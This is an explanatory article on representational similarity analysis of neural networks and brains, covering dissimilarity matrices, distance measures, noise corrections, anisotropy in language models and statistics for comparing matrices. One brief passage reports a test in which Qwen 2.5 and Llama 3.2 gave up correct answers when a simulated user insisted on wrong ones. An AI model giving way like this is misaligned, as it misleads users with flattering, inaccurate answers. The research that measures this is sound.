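# Representational Similarity Analysis of Neural Networks: Dissimilarity Matrices, Noise Ceilings and Controls for Shared Words

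## What representational similarity analysis compares

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems that process the same inputs, such as two language models, or a language model and a human brain. A researcher measures how much the responses to each pair of inputs differ within each system, then checks whether pairs that produce very different responses in one system also do so in the other. Neuroscientists developed the method in the 2000s to test computer models against brain recordings, and researchers studying neural networks for language began using it around 2018. The result is a single number, usually a correlation, which is easy to compute but harder to interpret.

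### Representations in a model and in a brain

A stimulus is one input, such as a word, sentence or image, that every system in the comparison receives. A system's representation of a stimulus is the activity it produces in response, written as a vector (an ordered list of numbers).

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored starting vector for each. Each layer of the model then updates these vectors in turn, using information from the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in a sentence about loans. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 24 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 1,024 numbers. To get one vector for a whole sentence, one has to combine the hidden states of its tokens, most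 simply by averaging them. Static word embeddings, an older kind of word vector, give each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector in both sentences.

Brain data usually come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner records these changes in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and a whole brain contains tens to hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers pick a region and estimate how strongly each of its voxels responded to a stimulus. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) call the resulting list of amplitudes the activity pattern and interpret it as the region's representation of the stimulus.

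Hidden units and voxels both supply lists of numbers, but the lists can't be matched entry by entry. They differ in length, and even if they didn't, there would be no reason to pair the seventeenth hidden unit with the seventeenth voxel. A voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons, while a hidden unit is one number in a calculation. The same problem arises between two networks. Swapping two units in a network, along with all the weights into and out of them, doesn't affect what the network computes, but a unit-by-unit comparison would register a change. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, the paper that named the method, treated this missing correspondence between model units and measurement channels as a central obstacle to testing network models on brain data. They proposed to stop comparing activity patterns across systems altogether.

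### From activity to distances

Within a single system, the representations of any two stimuli have the same length, with the same units in the same order, so a researcher can compute the distance between them. Doing this for every pair of stimuli produces a table with one row and one column per stimulus, called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). In its basic form, the RDM has zeros on the diagonal, because a stimulus does not differ from itself, and is symmetric, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. An RDM for n stimuli therefore has n(n−1)/2 distinct cells off the diagonal, which is 6 for 4 stimuli and 4,186 for 92.

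The researcher then builds a second RDM for the other system from the same stimuli in the same order. The two tables have the same size however many units or voxels went into them, and each cell concerns the same two stimuli in both. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the first system's representations of the stimuli, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the second's. One list holds the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ for every pair with i < j, the other holds the distance between yᵢ and yⱼ for the same pairs, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two lists. (The choice of distance affects the result, and the two systems need not use the same one.)

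*Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, a primer, likens this to comparing the street layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. São Paulo is much larger, but the two cities could still have the same layout.

The distances can also come from sources other than activity. Nili and colleagues list people's judgments of how different two things are, how often people confuse them, and how long people take to tell them apart. A hypothesis can also supply the distances. Someone who thinks that a brain region groups animals together can write down an RDM with small distances among the animals and large ones elsewhere, then compare it with the region's RDM.

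### An example with four sentences

Take four sentences, with invented numbers throughout:

- A: "The dog chased the cat"
- B: "The cat chased the dog"
- C: "A hound pursued a kitten"
- D: "The bank raised its rates"

A researcher feeds four sentences to a language model and computes the distance between the model's representations for each of the six pairs. A group of people rate how much each pair differs in meaning, from 0 to 1. The researcher also scores how much each pair differs in wording, from 0 if the two sentences have the same content words to 1 if they share none. Words like "the" and "a" don't count.

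| Pair | Model | Meaning (human ratings) | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AC | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| AD | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| BC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| BD | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CD | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is an RDM unrolled into a list. To compute the Pearson correlation between model and meaning, we first subtract each column's mean (0.6 for the model, 0.683 for the ratings) from its entries. Multiplying the resulting differences pair by pair and adding the products gives 0.48. The squared differences add up to 0.52 for the model and 0.708 for the ratings, so the correlation is 0.48 divided by the square root of 0.52 × 0.708, which is 0.79.

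The 0.79 is not good evidence on its own that the model represents what the sentences mean, because the same calculation with the word-overlap column gives 0.76. The meaning and overlap columns correlate with each other at only 0.24, and the model resembles each of them in different cells. People judged C to be almost a paraphrase of A (0.1) and placed B, where the dog and the cat trade places, further away (0.5). The model reverses this order, with B as A's nearest neighbour at 0.1 and C four times as far away. Its score against meaning is still high, partly because people and the model both place D, the sentence about the bank, far from the others. Slightly more than half of that 0.48 comes from the three pairs that include D, and a system that registered only the topic of a sentence would get those pairs right.

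A raw score therefore doesn't show how much of the agreement is due to shared words, or to different words with similar meanings. Averaging the static embeddings of the words in a sentence ignores their order, so A and B get the same vector and the distance AB is exactly 0. Sentence C would be close to both, since "hound" has a vector near that of "dog", and "kitten" near that of "cat". Suppose the six distances between these averages were 0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. They would correlate with the human ratings at 0.87, higher than the language model did, even though the averages contain no information about who chased whom.

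Visual similarity can raise the same concern as shared words. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) discussed this for a network trained to match pictures with spoken captions. An upper layer of such a network might agree well with an RDM built from the captions' speech sounds even if it encodes only what is in the picture, because captions of similar pictures also tend to sound alike. They therefore measured how much of the agreement remained after controlling statistically for visual similarity.

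Interpreting the 0.79 also requires knowing how high the score could have been. People disagree about how different two sentences are, and the same person will give somewhat different ratings next week. Brain scans are noisier still. Even a model that captured the meaning of the four sentences perfectly would score below 1, because it couldn't predict the noise in the ratings. If a second group of raters reproduced the first group's list almost exactly, a model scoring 0.79 would still have considerable room to improve. If the two groups' lists matched only loosely, 0.79 might be about as high as any model could score. For a brain region, the limit may be far lower than that. Researchers call an estimate of this limit the noise ceiling.

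### Origins, and the move to language

The idea is older than brain scanning. In *Second-order isomorphism of internal representations* (1970), a paper about the shapes of US states, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that objects that resemble each other should have internal representations that resemble each other. They called this match between relations a second-order isomorphism, and argued for looking for it instead of a resemblance between an object and its representation. Nothing in the head has to be square for someone to remember a square. Edelman (1996), in *Representation is Representation of Similarities*, built on this idea a theory of vision in which the brain represents a shape by its similarity to a number of reference shapes. Edelman and colleagues later applied the idea to fMRI, and the review *Examining Similarity Structure* reports that the arrangement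 of object categories they found in voxel patterns from human visual cortex was close to the arrangement in people's own similarity judgments.

The 2008 paper added a general framework for using RDMs to compare brain measurements, behaviour and computational models, with statistical tests for the comparison. This allowed Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini, with several colleagues, to compare electrode recordings from monkeys with fMRI scans of humans who had looked at the same pictures, even though no monkey neuron corresponds to a particular human voxel.

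Researchers on artificial networks borrowed the method about ten years later. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), an early example without a language model, trained two networks to play a naming game. A Sender received two pictures and passed on one symbol, and a Receiver had to pick out the right picture from the symbol. The inputs were vectors from an image-recognition network that already separated dogs from chairs quite well, and the researchers expected training to make the players' representations more similar to each other and to those inputs. When the players learned to communicate, their RDMs did converge, to a score of 0.98, but the score between either player and the inputs was 0.33. The players also won 95% of games in which random noise replaced the pictures, so the representations they shared had little to do with the kinds of objects shown. A high score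 between two systems is therefore evidence that they draw similar distinctions, but it doesn't show which distinctions those are.

In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) built one RDM from the vectors a network produced for English sentences and compared it with another built from the sentences' syntax trees, treating trees as more similar the more fragments they shared. BERT and InferSent, another sentence encoder, matched the trees better than untrained networks did, and better than a bag-of-words representation, which records which words occur but not their order. BERT's match was strongest in its intermediate layers.

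In *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2019) compared differences between BERT-large's layers with human reading times. They ran 2,368 newspaper sentences through the model and built an RDM for each layer, covering about 2.8 million sentence pairs. For each sentence, they then measured how similar its distances to all the others were in two layers. This similarity was lower for sentences that took longer to read, according to eye-tracking records from ten readers. For neighbouring layers in the middle of the network, the correlation between similarity and reading time reached −0.88. Average word frequency correlated with reading time at only −0.20, so rare words alone are an unlikely explanation.

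### How RSA differs from probes and encoding models

Much of the work on what language models represent instead uses a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property of the input from the model's hidden states, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds on sentences outside its training set, a linear readout can recover the property from those states. A probe can put all its weight on the few dimensions that carry the property and ignore the rest. Plain RSA has no weights to train, so every dimension counts according to how much it affects the distances. Chrupała and Alishahi note that a probe may recover sentence length almost perfectly from a representation whose RDM hardly correlates with differences in length, because the representation encodes many other things too. Chrupała and colleagues found something similar in a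 speech-recognition network. A classifier applied to single moments of speech recovered clearly more information about speech sounds from the trained network than from an untrained one, while RSA on single moments gave low scores and barely separated the two networks. A low RSA score is thus weak evidence that a representation lacks a piece of information.

Probe accuracy can miss differences in distance that a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) records. Abdou and colleagues point out that a probe may distinguish A from B, and C from D, with 100% accuracy even when one pair is much further apart than the other.

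In brain research the main alternative to RSA is the encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's features, typically with a separate set of weights for each voxel. It makes explicit predictions about new stimuli, which can be tested against new scans. Its drawback, according to van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, is its flexibility. The model has so many features that even the largest datasets cannot fully determine the weights of a linear regression, and seemingly minor choices about how to constrain those weights can change the results substantially. The outcome also depends on the direction of prediction. One system's features may predict a second system well while the second system's features predict the first barely better than chance, whereas an RSA score is the same in both directions.

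## From activations to a dissimilarity matrix

In the four-sentence example, the model's distances were given. To compute them, a researcher has to choose a distance measure, a way to handle noise in the recordings and, for a language model, the hidden states that represent a sentence. These choices can matter as much as the choice of systems to compare. In a 2026 study described below, vectors extracted from one model in two ways agreed less than vectors extracted from two models in the same way.

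### Four distance measures

Suppose a brain region has three voxels, and three stimuli produce the representations x = (1, 2, 3), y = (2, 4, 6) and z = (3, 4, 5). The squared Euclidean distance between two representations is the sum of the squared differences across voxels. Between x and y it is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and between x and z it is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. This measure doesn't account for how reliable each voxel is, so a difference of 2 counts the same in a noisy voxel as in a reliable one.

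The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine distance therefore does not depend on the vectors' lengths. Since y is x doubled, the two point in the same direction and the cosine distance between them is 0. The cosine distance between x and z is 0.017.

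The correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between two representations across voxels. Computing r involves subtracting each vector's mean, so this distance ignores the overall level of activity as well as the vector's length. The vector z is x with 2 added to every entry, so the correlation distance between x and z is 0, as it is between x and y. If u and v are the two vectors after subtracting their means and scaling each to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between u and v is 2(1 − r), which is twice the correlation distance.

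Removing the mean can make sense in fMRI, because pooling neurons into voxels gives the population's average activity more weight than it has in the neurons themselves. The scaling step is riskier. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that two stimuli that don't drive a region at all produce patterns of pure noise, which correlate at about 0 and so have a correlation distance of about 1. The two stimuli look far apart in the RDM, even though nobody could tell from the recordings which one the person had seen.

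The Mahalanobis distance measures differences relative to the noise. Its squared form is (x − y)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − y), where the matrix Σ contains the noise variance of each voxel and the noise covariance of each pair of voxels. When the voxels' noise is uncorrelated, the formula divides each voxel's squared difference by its noise variance and sums the results. A difference of 10 in a voxel with noise variance 100 then adds 1 to the total, while a difference of 2 in a voxel with variance 1 adds 4. More generally, the distance gives less weight to differences along noisier directions, and it tracks how well a linear decoder could tell the two stimuli apart.

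### Why noise inflates distances

If someone looks at the same picture twice, the scanner records two different representations, so the distance between them is greater than zero. More generally, noise makes stimuli look further apart than they are, and for the squared Euclidean distance the error is easy to derive.

Let δ be the true difference between two stimuli in one channel (a voxel, electrode or neuron). The measured difference is δ + e − f, where e and f are the noise in the two measurements. Its square is

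δ² + 2δ(e − f) + (e − f)².

If the noise averages zero, so does the middle term. The last term doesn't, because a square is never negative. It averages 2s² when e and f are independent and each has variance s². The expected squared distance over P channels is therefore the true squared distance plus 2Ps².

With 100 channels and a noise variance of 1 per channel, noise adds 200 to every cell on average. Two stimuli with identical true representations therefore have an average measured squared distance of 200, and two with a true squared distance of 50 have an average of 250. Averaging over repeated presentations reduces the noise variance but never brings it to zero.

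Adding 200 to every cell does limited harm, since it leaves the order of the cells unchanged. An error that differs between cells can change their order. Some stimuli may produce noisier estimates than others, or two stimuli may share noise because they came close together in the scan. If the noise in the two estimates has covariance c in each channel, the added amount falls to 2P(s² − c). With c = 0.5 in the example, noise adds 100 instead of 200, so a pair with a true distance of 50 comes out at 150, which is less than the 200 for a pair of identical stimuli with independent noise.

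### Crossvalidated distances

The 2Ps² arises because squaring multiplies the noise by itself. To avoid this, a researcher can measure the difference between the two stimuli twice, in independent halves of the data, and multiply the first difference by the second. In one channel, the two halves give δ + u and δ + v, where u and v are the noise in each. Their product is

δ² + δu + δv + uv.

Both δu and δv average zero, and so does uv, because u and v are independent, so only δ² remains. Summing the products over channels gives the crossvalidated squared distance, which on average equals the true squared distance. With more than two independent sets of measurements, one averages the result over all pairs of different sets. The crossvalidated version of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which puts Σ⁻¹ between the two differences, is called "crossnobis".

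A crossvalidated distance can be negative. Suppose the measured difference between two identical stimuli across two voxels is (3, −1) in the first half of the data and (−2, 2) in the second. Both differences are pure noise, and multiplying them voxel by voxel and adding the results gives −6 − 2 = −8. An ordinary squared distance from either half would be positive (10 or 8). Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that crossvalidated estimates scatter symmetrically around 0 when the true distance is 0. They prefer the word "dissimilarity" for these estimates because a true distance can't be negative. Replacing the negative values with zeros would bring back the upward bias, so van den Bosch and colleagues advise keeping them.

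Their 2025 toolbox paper recommends moving away from the correlation distance that the founding RSA paper used. For fMRI, they advise measuring distances relative to the noise, because some voxels are much noisier than others and neighbouring voxels share much of their noise. If the experiment repeated each stimulus in independent runs, the distances can be crossvalidated, which gives the crossnobis estimate and a meaningful zero. Without such repeats, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance still ranks the pairs correctly as long as the noise is independent and equally large for all stimuli. If the noise is uneven as well, no formula can recover even the order of the distances, and they advise changing the experiment. Where both approaches are valid, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance varies slightly less from one experiment to the next than the crossvalidated one, when paired with a suitable way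 of comparing the matrices.

### Getting one vector from a language model

A language model has no measurement noise of this kind, because the same text run through the same weights gives the same hidden states, apart from rounding. But something similar to noise appears when the stimulus is a concept instead of a text. To find a model's representation of "afraid", researchers usually average its hidden states over several passages about fear, and different passages would give a different average.

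Researchers also have to decide which tokens to use. In models that process text from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can carry information from the whole text, which is a reason to use it alone. But the last token is often a full stop, and its hidden state may reflect punctuation as much as content. Averaging over all tokens avoids relying on one, but it includes hidden states from the beginning of the text, when the model had processed little of it. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) uses a compromise for short stories about emotions, averaging from the 50th token onward.

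The layer matters as well, sometimes from one layer to the next. Hollowell studied six versions of Gemma 2, an openly available Google model, in three sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. One question was whether larger models order emotions more as people do by arousal, meaning how activating an emotion is. Hollowell took the direction along which a model's emotion vectors varied second most and correlated the emotions' positions on it with human arousal ratings. In the base models, trained only to predict text, the correlation rose by 0.168 from the smallest to the largest. The analysis used the layer two-thirds of the way up, which for the smallest model meant rounding 17.33 down to 17. At layer 18, that model's correlation was 0.656 instead of 0.499, and the rise with size shrank to 0.012. (Trying many layers and reporting the best one causes a separate problem, which the next section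 takes up.)

After extracting the vectors, researchers often centre them by subtracting the average vector. This doesn't change Euclidean distances, because the difference between any two vectors stays the same, but it can greatly change cosine distances. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

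Some researchers go further and remove whole directions. Hollowell removed those along which emotionally neutral dialogues varied most, assuming that they carry things like word frequency and formatting. The effect was large for vectors built only from the models' stored token vectors, before any layer had run. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the correlation between the main direction of these vectors and human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is rose from less than 0.08 to about 0.5. The correlation with arousal ratings fell in all six models, so the cleaning also removed something that agreed with human ratings.

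### How a few dimensions can dominate

The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) show on a small scale what happens in real models. The average cosine similarity between the hidden states of random pairs of tokens from a text is often far above zero, and in some layers it is close to 1. The vectors point in nearly the same direction whatever the tokens are, which is called anisotropy.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to a few dimensions in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate the contribution of each of the 768 dimensions. In XLNet's two most anisotropic layers, a single dimension contributed at least 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In the dot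 product of two such vectors, the large dimension adds about 32,400, and the remaining 767 together can add only a few hundred.

A large but constant dimension would push all similarities toward 1 without changing which pairs are more similar than others. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension and recomputed the similarities. In BERT's eleventh layer, the new values explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so that one dimension had largely determined which tokens counted as similar. Many of the dominant dimensions responded to full stops or to the first position in the text. Yet setting the dominant dimensions to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions.

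The best remedy was to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean over a large sample of tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities then agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer, and late layers that had seemed to lose word meaning did about as well as middle ones. Subtracting the mean without rescaling wasn't enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also varied widely across tokens. Replacing the numbers in each vector with their ranks also helped, though often less.

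Standardising resembles the division by noise in the Mahalanobis distance, but it divides each dimension by its standard deviation across tokens, which includes any differences between tokens that the model encodes. It therefore gives a dimension that hardly varies the same weight as one that varies widely. The evidence for standardising is that it improves the match with human ratings and that some of the largest dimensions matter little to the model's predictions.

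How much this matters depends on the layer. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, used a rank-based distance because of the 2021 result, but got nearly identical results when they repeated their comparisons with word meaning using Euclidean and cosine distance. They studied the stored token vectors of two models, with 12 and 7 billion parameters. The 2021 study had also found that removing a few dimensions made little difference at the token-vector stage in three of its four models, and that the problem was worst in later layers.

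### Twenty-one emotions in twelve models

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, April 2026), a single-author preprint, illustrates these choices in a comparison of recent models. Jeong compared twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to see whether they arrange emotion concepts in the same way. The models formed six pairs, each with a base version and an instruct version that had further training to follow instructions. Jeong counted each pair as a family: Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Gemma-3 1B.

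Jeong gave every model the same short passages, each describing someone in one of 21 states, such as afraid, grateful, brooding or neutral. Jeong recorded the hidden state at the last token, averaged it over the passages for each emotion, and subtracted the mean of the 21 averages. The cosine similarities between these vectors formed a table with 210 distinct cells for each model. Jeong then compared the tables using Spearman correlation, which depends only on the rank order of the values. The number of passages is unclear, because the methods section describes several per emotion while an appendix mentions 21 emotion-labelled passages.

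For each model, Jeong used the layer where the average cosine similarity among the 21 centred vectors was lowest, reasoning that the emotions are furthest apart there. These layers lay between 35% and 58% of the way up. However, this average is a poor guide to how well a layer separates the emotions. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if they all have the same length, their average cosine similarity is exactly −1/20, however they are arranged. (With length 1, the squared length of their sum is 21 plus 420 times the average cosine, which must equal 0.) The average can differ from −1/20 only when the lengths are unequal.

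The instruct versions of the five models other than Gemma correlated with each other at between 0.74 and 0.92, with a mean of 0.83. The highest value was for the two Llama models, which are generations of the same line and so hardly independent. Base and instruct versions of the same model correlated at 0.92 or more. Jeong also singled out Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen gave up its correct answer in 80% of the scenarios and Llama in 20%, yet their emotion tables correlated at 0.81. Jeong concluded that such differences in behaviour arise somewhere other than in the representation of emotions. That may be right, but the test is weak, because there is little reason to expect a model's tendency to give up correct answers to be related to how it arranges emotions.

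Gemma-3 1B base was the exception, correlating with the other eleven models at between 0.17 and 0.25, and with its own instruct version at only 0.19. Its anisotropy, which Jeong measured on twenty neutral sentences such as "Today is Tuesday", was 0.997, compared with 0.49 to 0.85 for the five other families. Jeong suggests that the vectors are so nearly parallel that the differences between them are mostly noise. If so, the low correlations would reflect a measurement failure rather than how Gemma represents emotions.

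This is plausible but not established. Jeong measured anisotropy before centring, which removes a large component that all the vectors share, so high anisotropy doesn't by itself make the table of similarities unreliable. Rounding could make it unreliable, because Jeong ran all the models in fp16, a 16-bit number format with about three significant digits. Near 10,000, neighbouring fp16 numbers are 8 apart, so smaller differences between two emotions would disappear. The format also can't hold numbers above 65,504, and Gemma-3 base returned invalid values from about layer 12 onward. Jeong used layer 9, which comes before that point, but acknowledges that only a rerun at higher precision could show how much rounding contributed.

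A few high-variance dimensions may also dominate the centred vectors, as they do in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Jeong centred the vectors but did not standardise them. If one dimension dominated, most vectors would point in one of two opposite directions along it, and their cosine similarities would move toward 1 and −1. Gemma-3 base did have by far the widest spread of similarities among the twelve models, with a standard deviation of 0.33 against 0.17 for the next highest. Jeong's interpretation is hard to follow, since the paper treats a wide spread as a sign that a model distinguishes the emotions well but describes Gemma-3 base as barely distinguishing them.

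### Why rescaling the matrix doesn't help

Shifting and rescaling a finished RDM to correct for anisotropy does not change its correlations with other RDMs, because correlation is unaffected by subtracting a constant from every cell or dividing every cell by a positive constant. In a pilot analysis, Jeong subtracted from every cell a baseline computed from the model's anisotropy, then divided by the standard deviation of the cells. The correlations between models stayed exactly the same.

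Replacing every distance d in one RDM with (d − a)/b, where b is positive, doesn't change its Pearson correlation with another RDM. Subtracting a shifts each cell and the mean by the same amount, so the cells' deviations from the mean stay the same. Dividing by b scales the deviations and their standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels because the Pearson correlation divides one by the other. The Spearman correlation doesn't change either, since it depends only on the order of the cells, and any other adjustment that preserves this order, linear or not, also leaves it unchanged.

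An effective correction has to standardise the vectors or remove their dominant directions before any distance is computed. Jeong left that for later work and recommended reporting each model's anisotropy next to its correlations and distrusting comparisons where anisotropy exceeds about 0.95. Gemma-3 1B instruct, at 0.982, is also suspect by that rule. Yet it correlated with the five other instruct models at 0.53 to 0.63, well above the base version's correlations, so the threshold doesn't separate usable tables from useless ones very cleanly.

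### One model, several protocols

For two of the instruct models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, Jeong also compared emotion tables made from the same model by different methods. One method, described above, takes hidden states as the model reads passages, and the other takes them from short stories the model writes about each emotion. Jeong varied the settings of the second method and also ran it with the model's weights stored as 8-bit integers (INT8), which saves memory but reduces precision.

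| Comparison within one model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading against writing, both fp16 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Writing with two different sets of settings, both fp16 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Writing with the same settings, fp16 against INT8 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Reading in fp16 against writing in INT8 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

All of these are below 0.74, the lowest correlation between any two of the five instruct models given the same passages. Software differences are unlikely to explain the gap, because when Jeong extracted vectors from Llama 3.2 with two libraries, the tables correlated at 0.99999.

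The second row looks the most alarming, because both versions would count as "generation-based extraction" in a methods section. They differed in eight settings, including the layer, the token position and what Jeong subtracted to centre the vectors. One version also used ten stories from each of five prompts for every emotion, while the other used one story from one prompt. A vector based on a single story is bound to be noisy, so part of the disagreement may be due to too little text. Jeong didn't test the eight settings separately. The paper also defines one of the two versions inconsistently, as INT8 in the main text and as fp16 in a figure caption. Only the caption fits the table, because if that version were INT8, the second and third rows would be the same comparison.

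For Mistral, going from fp16 to INT8 with all other settings fixed gave a correlation of 0.22, which Jeong takes as a sign that lower precision rearranges most of the geometry. But the INT8 table correlated at 0.41 with the fp16 table from reading passages, while the fp16 table from writing, which should be more accurate, correlated with it at only 0.09. If INT8 had destroyed most of the structure, we would expect the opposite. Something else may have gone wrong in the fp16 writing run, or the tables may be too noisy for such comparisons. We can't tell which without repeated extractions under identical settings. The results from these two models are good evidence that the protocol matters, but weak evidence about how much of the damage comes from precision.

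Hollowell's October 2026 study used far more text, with 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, and kept the protocol the same for all six Gemma 2 models. The models' similarity tables agreed above 0.99 in all nine comparisons between models that differed only in size or only in instruction training. That figure isn't directly comparable with Jeong's, because Hollowell measured agreement with the cosine between tables instead of a rank correlation, and all six models belong to one family. Each study used the same texts for all its models, so some of the agreement could come from the words in those texts.

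## Comparing two matrices, and what chance produces

The same two matrices can score quite differently on a cosine, which Hollowell used, and on a rank correlation, which Jeong used. A score is also hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated systems would get. Unrelated systems average zero on some statistics but can reach 0.8 on others.

### Five statistics

The N = n(n−1)/2 distinct cells of one RDM are labelled a₁, a₂ and so on, and the matching cells of the other are labelled b₁, b₂ and so on. Schütt and colleagues say that a statistic comparing two RDMs should, at a minimum, be highest when the RDMs are identical and not depend on their units, because distances between hidden states and distances between voxel patterns have no common scale.

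The Pearson correlation, with ā and b̄ for the two means, is

r = Σ(aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₖ − ā)² × Σ(bₖ − b̄)²).

Shifting or rescaling an RDM doesn't change Pearson's r, so Pearson correlation suits a model that predicts distances only up to a scale and a shift. Ignoring shifts helps when noise has raised every cell by about the same amount, but it also discards the zero point.

The Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to the ranks of the cells, so it assumes only that the model predicts their order. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations for brain data because fMRI may distort the distances between neural responses nonlinearly.

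Kendall's tau-a also uses only the order, but takes the cells two at a time. If C is the number of pairs of cells that both RDMs put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders, then

tau-a = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2).

The cosine, Σaₖbₖ / √(Σaₖ² × Σbₖ²), does not subtract the means. Using it assumes that the model predicts the ratios between distances. Ratios require a meaningful zero, which crossvalidated distances have.

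Pearson and cosine both ignore the fact that the errors in different cells are related. The distances AB and AC both contain the noise in the measurement of A. Suppose that the noise is normally distributed, independent and equally large for all stimuli, and that the true distances are zero. The measured differences A − B and A − C then correlate at 0.5, since half the noise in each comes from A. Their squares correlate at 0.5² = 0.25, and so do the errors in the two squared distances. Errors in AB and CD, which share no stimulus, are uncorrelated. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, put these relations into a covariance matrix V and defined the whitened cosine:

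aᵀV⁻¹b / √(aᵀV⁻¹a × bᵀV⁻¹b).

Whitening adjusts for correlated noise in the cells of an RDM, as the Mahalanobis distance does for voxels. If one badly measured stimulus shifts its whole row, the shift counts for less. The scores then vary less between repetitions of an experiment, which makes it easier to tell models apart. When Schütt and colleagues tried to identify areas of mouse visual cortex from their RDMs, the whitened statistics worked better on average, although the unwhitened ones did slightly better in some cases.

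### Ties in categorical models

A hypothesis such as "this region separates animals from objects" gives an RDM with only two values, one for pairs within a category and one for pairs across categories. Most of its cells are tied, and such a model can get a higher Spearman correlation than the correct one.

Suppose four cells have the true order 1, 2, 3, 4, where the first two are distances within a category and the last two are distances across categories. Noise never mixes the two groups, but the measured order within each group is right only 60% of the time. A model with the true order has an average Spearman correlation of 0.84 with the measured order, while a categorical model, with ranks 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, always has a correlation of 0.89. With tau-a, the true model averages 0.73 and the categorical model gets 0.67.

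Spearman and tau-a treat ties differently because their denominators differ. Spearman divides by the spread of the model's ranks, which ties reduce, so leaving pairs tied lowers a model's score only a little. Tau-a always divides by the total number of pairs, including those the model leaves tied. Ordering two cells therefore raises a model's tau-a on average whenever the order is right more than half the time.

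Nili and colleagues found the same problem in simulated recordings of 92 stimuli from 12 subjects. With Spearman, two categorical models scored significantly higher than the model that had generated the data, but with tau-a that model scored highest. Tau-a is slow to compute for large RDMs, so Schütt and colleagues proposed a faster rank correlation called rho-a. Spearman is a good alternative when none of the models predict tied dissimilarities.

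### Thousands of pairs from a hundred stimuli

An experiment with 108 stimuli gives 5,778 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each stimulus appears in 107 of them, so an unusual or badly measured stimulus affects 107 cells at once. An ordinary significance test for a correlation ignores this dependence, and with 5,778 pairs even a correlation of 0.03 would count as significant.

The usual solution, the Mantel test, shuffles the stimuli instead of the cells. One keeps the first RDM fixed and randomly reorders the stimuli of the second, moving its rows and columns together. Each row keeps the same values, so the shuffled RDM has the same internal structure as the original, and only the match between the two systems is lost. Repeating this many times produces a permutation null, the set of scores that arise when stimuli are paired at random. The p-value is the share of scores, including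 the original, that are at least as high as the original.

The four sentences from the first section have only 24 possible labellings, so we can check them all. The model's correlation with the human ratings was 0.79. An ordinary one-sided test that treats the six pairs as independent would give a p-value of 0.03. But 4 of the 24 labellings give a correlation of at least 0.79, so the p-value is 0.17. Two of them reach 0.99 because they assign the paraphrases' ratings to A and B, the model's closest pair.

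The table shows how the five statistics behave on the same example. Its whitened cosine is calculated as if all values were squared distances with equal and independent noise.

| Statistic | Model against meaning | Average over all 24 labellings |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.79 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.85 | 0 |
| Tau-a | 0.60 | 0 |
| Cosine | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The zeros hold for any two RDMs. Over all labellings, each cell of the second RDM lands in every position equally often, so the average shuffled RDM has the same value everywhere, and its covariance with the first RDM is zero. Shuffling doesn't change the spread of the cells, so the average Pearson correlation is also exactly zero. The same argument works for ranks, and a similar one works for tau-a. The average cosine is above zero because the cosine doesn't subtract the mean, and two lists of positive numbers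 have a positive cosine in any order.

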